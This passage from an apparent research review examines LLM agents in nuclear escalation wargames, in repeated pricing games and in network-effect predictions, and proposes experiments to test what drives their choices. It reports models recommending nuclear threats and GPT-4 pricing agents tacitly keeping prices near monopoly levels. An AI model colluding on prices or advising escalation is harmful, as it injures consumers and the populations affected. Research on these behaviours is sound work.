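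*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), also found differences between models. Eight models gave advice in 76 escalation scenarios by choosing from five options. ERNIE recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM most often, in 23%. Seven of the eight models made this recommendation most often when advising North Korea. But a single answer doesn't reliably show a model's tendencies, because all five runs of the same prompt gave the same answer only 43% of the time.

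Small changes to the prompt or sampling settings can also reduce escalation. In the wargame in *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight simulated nations chose from 27 actions over 14 days, and all five models tested escalated. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of this wargame with a small model, Mistral 7B. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the model's average escalation score by 48%, and asking it to write down strategies for de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57%. The model may just have followed the hint in the prompt, so the 57% drop doesn't show that it understood its rivals better.

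These explanations can all be partly right. A goal may lead a model to use strategies it learned from its training text, and a menu may make those strategies easier to choose. League and Dawson propose an experiment with one scenario and one fixed version of a model, in which players either set their own goals or receive them, and either write their own moves or choose them from a menu. A few hundred runs would show whether the goals, the menu or the combination causes escalation. Repeating the experiment with other models and scenarios would show how much the answer depends on the model and scenario used.

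Another test is needed, in which the lower action gains territory in Payne's game and the players are told so. A model that plays to win should then de-escalate, while one that repeats familiar Cold War strategy would keep escalating. League and Dawson saw something like this repetition in their Napoleonic wargames, where France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game.

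The training explanation is the hardest to test, because outsiders can't retrain commercial models. Comparing a model before and after training on human feedback would help. In the wargame by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-4-Base escalated most and was the only model without such training. This fits Payne's suggestion that the training restrains GPT-5.2, though GPT-4-Base may have differed from the other models in other ways too.

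### Comparison with human experts

No human experts have played Payne's game, so its results can't show whether the models escalate more than people would. The closest comparison is a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which models and national-security experts played the same US–China wargame, which had no nuclear options. Payne describes the models in that study as significantly more aggressive than the experts, but Lamparth and colleagues, as quoted by Touchent, wrote only that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and depend heavily on the scenario.

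Models could closely match experts' choices without reasoning as experts do. To test whether they reason alike, researchers would need to change something experts respond to, such as the opponent's background, and see whether the models' choices shift in the same way. According to Payne's summary of the study, the models failed to represent such differences between opponents.

### Pricing agents that keep prices high

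Markets are easier to analyse than crises because economists can calculate what firms should charge if they compete only once. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, but not the demand formula. The agents couldn't communicate, and their prompts contained no suggestion to cooperate.

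With a production cost of 1, firm 1's sales at prices p₁ and p₂ are

q₁ = 100 e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1),

and its profit is (p₁ − 1)q₁. The table uses this formula to show the incentive to undercut.

| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

The top row shows the equilibrium of a single period, and the middle row shows what a monopolist owning both firms would choose. At the monopoly price, either firm gains by cutting its price to 1.66, unless the other then cuts its own. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of lasting retaliation can make it worth keeping prices high. Since this threat can sustain many price levels, the repeated game has no single correct price.

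The agents charged more than the competitive price under both prompts tested. One prompt contained repeated instructions to protect profits, and the other included a note that a lower price usually sells more. The first prompt led to higher prices than the second and to total profits close to a monopolist's. Fish and colleagues report similar results for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort.

Agents could arrive at high prices without reasoning about each other, for example by keeping any price that had recently been profitable. Some prices were even above the monopoly level, which is hard to explain as skilled cooperation because both firms earn less at those prices.

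To look for retaliation, Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price depended on the previous period:

own price now = constant + γ × own last price + δ × rival's last price.

With the prompt about profits, γ was 0.484 and δ was 0.103. If the rival cut its price by 0.10 for one period, the agent would cut its own by about 0.01 in the next period and by half as much in the period after that. Under the other prompt, δ was only 0.022. The researchers interpret this as a pattern of reward and punishment.

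The estimated punishment is too weak to protect the monopoly price. If firm 1 cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 and kept it there, these estimates imply that firm 2's price would eventually fall by 0.26 × 0.103 / (1 − 0.484), or about 0.05. Firm 1 would still earn about 39 per period instead of 34. The agents might react more strongly to a large cut than to the ordinary price changes behind the estimate. But part of δ might not reflect retaliation, because δ can also be positive when the two prices drift in the same direction.

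Changing what the agents had written gives better evidence. Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the simulation, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and erased its other notes. The agent's next price rose by an average of 0.039, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Replacing the plans with a sentence about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038, so erasing the notes can't explain both results.

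The agents' plans therefore affect their prices. It is less clear that fear of a price war is a major cause of the high prices, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the plans mentioned one. Fish and colleagues argue that this fear can influence an agent without appearing in its text, because the inserted sentence had less effect under the prompt that already led to high prices.

A rival run by a simple program would be a clearer test. One program could charge 1.92 whatever the agent does, while another could match every price cut for several periods. An agent that understands its rival should learn to charge about 1.66 against the first program and keep its price high against the second. An agent that just repeats profitable prices would have no reason to treat the two programs so differently at the start, when both charge the same price.

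### Predicting how many others will join

With network effects, a product or event becomes more valuable as more people join. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, illustrate this with six scholars deciding whether to attend a conference. Scholar i values the trip itself at i, gains β for each other scholar who attends, and pays a cost p. The scholar attends if

i + βN − p ≥ 0,

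where N is the number of others attending. Suppose p = 4.4 and β = 0.5. Scholars 5 and 6 attend even if nobody else does. Scholar 4 can then count on two others and gains 4 + 1 − 4.4 = 0.6, so scholar 4 attends too. Scholar 3 can count on three others and gains 0.1. Scholar 2 would lose 0.4 even with four others there, so exactly four scholars attend.

In the main experiment, 50 agents based on GPT-5, with personal values from 0 to 49, each predicted how many would take part. The prices were chosen so that the equilibrium number was 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50. On average, the agents predicted too few participants at low prices and too many at high prices, and their predictions differed widely from one another.

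Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents don't reason their way to the equilibrium. But some of the pattern is unavoidable, because any wrong prediction must be too low when the correct answer is 50 and too high when it is 0. Guesses near the middle would produce the same pattern at other prices, except those close to the middle. The agents may also have lacked information they needed. In the six-scholar example, the researchers list a scholar's own value among the things the scholar knows, but not the others' values, which the calculation requires. An agent that had to guess those values might reasonably use its own as a guide, and agents with different values would then make different predictions.

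In repeated games, the agents also saw past prices and participation. Longer histories brought their predictions closer together and nearer to the equilibrium when prices had moved steadily up or down, but had little effect when prices had jumped around. The improvement could come from simple extrapolation. In a steady sequence, the equilibrium number changes by ten each round, so an agent that has seen roughly 10, 20 and 30 participants can predict 40 without considering anyone's decision.

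Changing the size of the price cuts would distinguish the two explanations. For example, successive cuts could raise the number who join in equilibrium from 10 to 20 to 30, and then only to 33. An agent that extends the trend would predict about 40, while one that works out who would join at the new price would predict 33.
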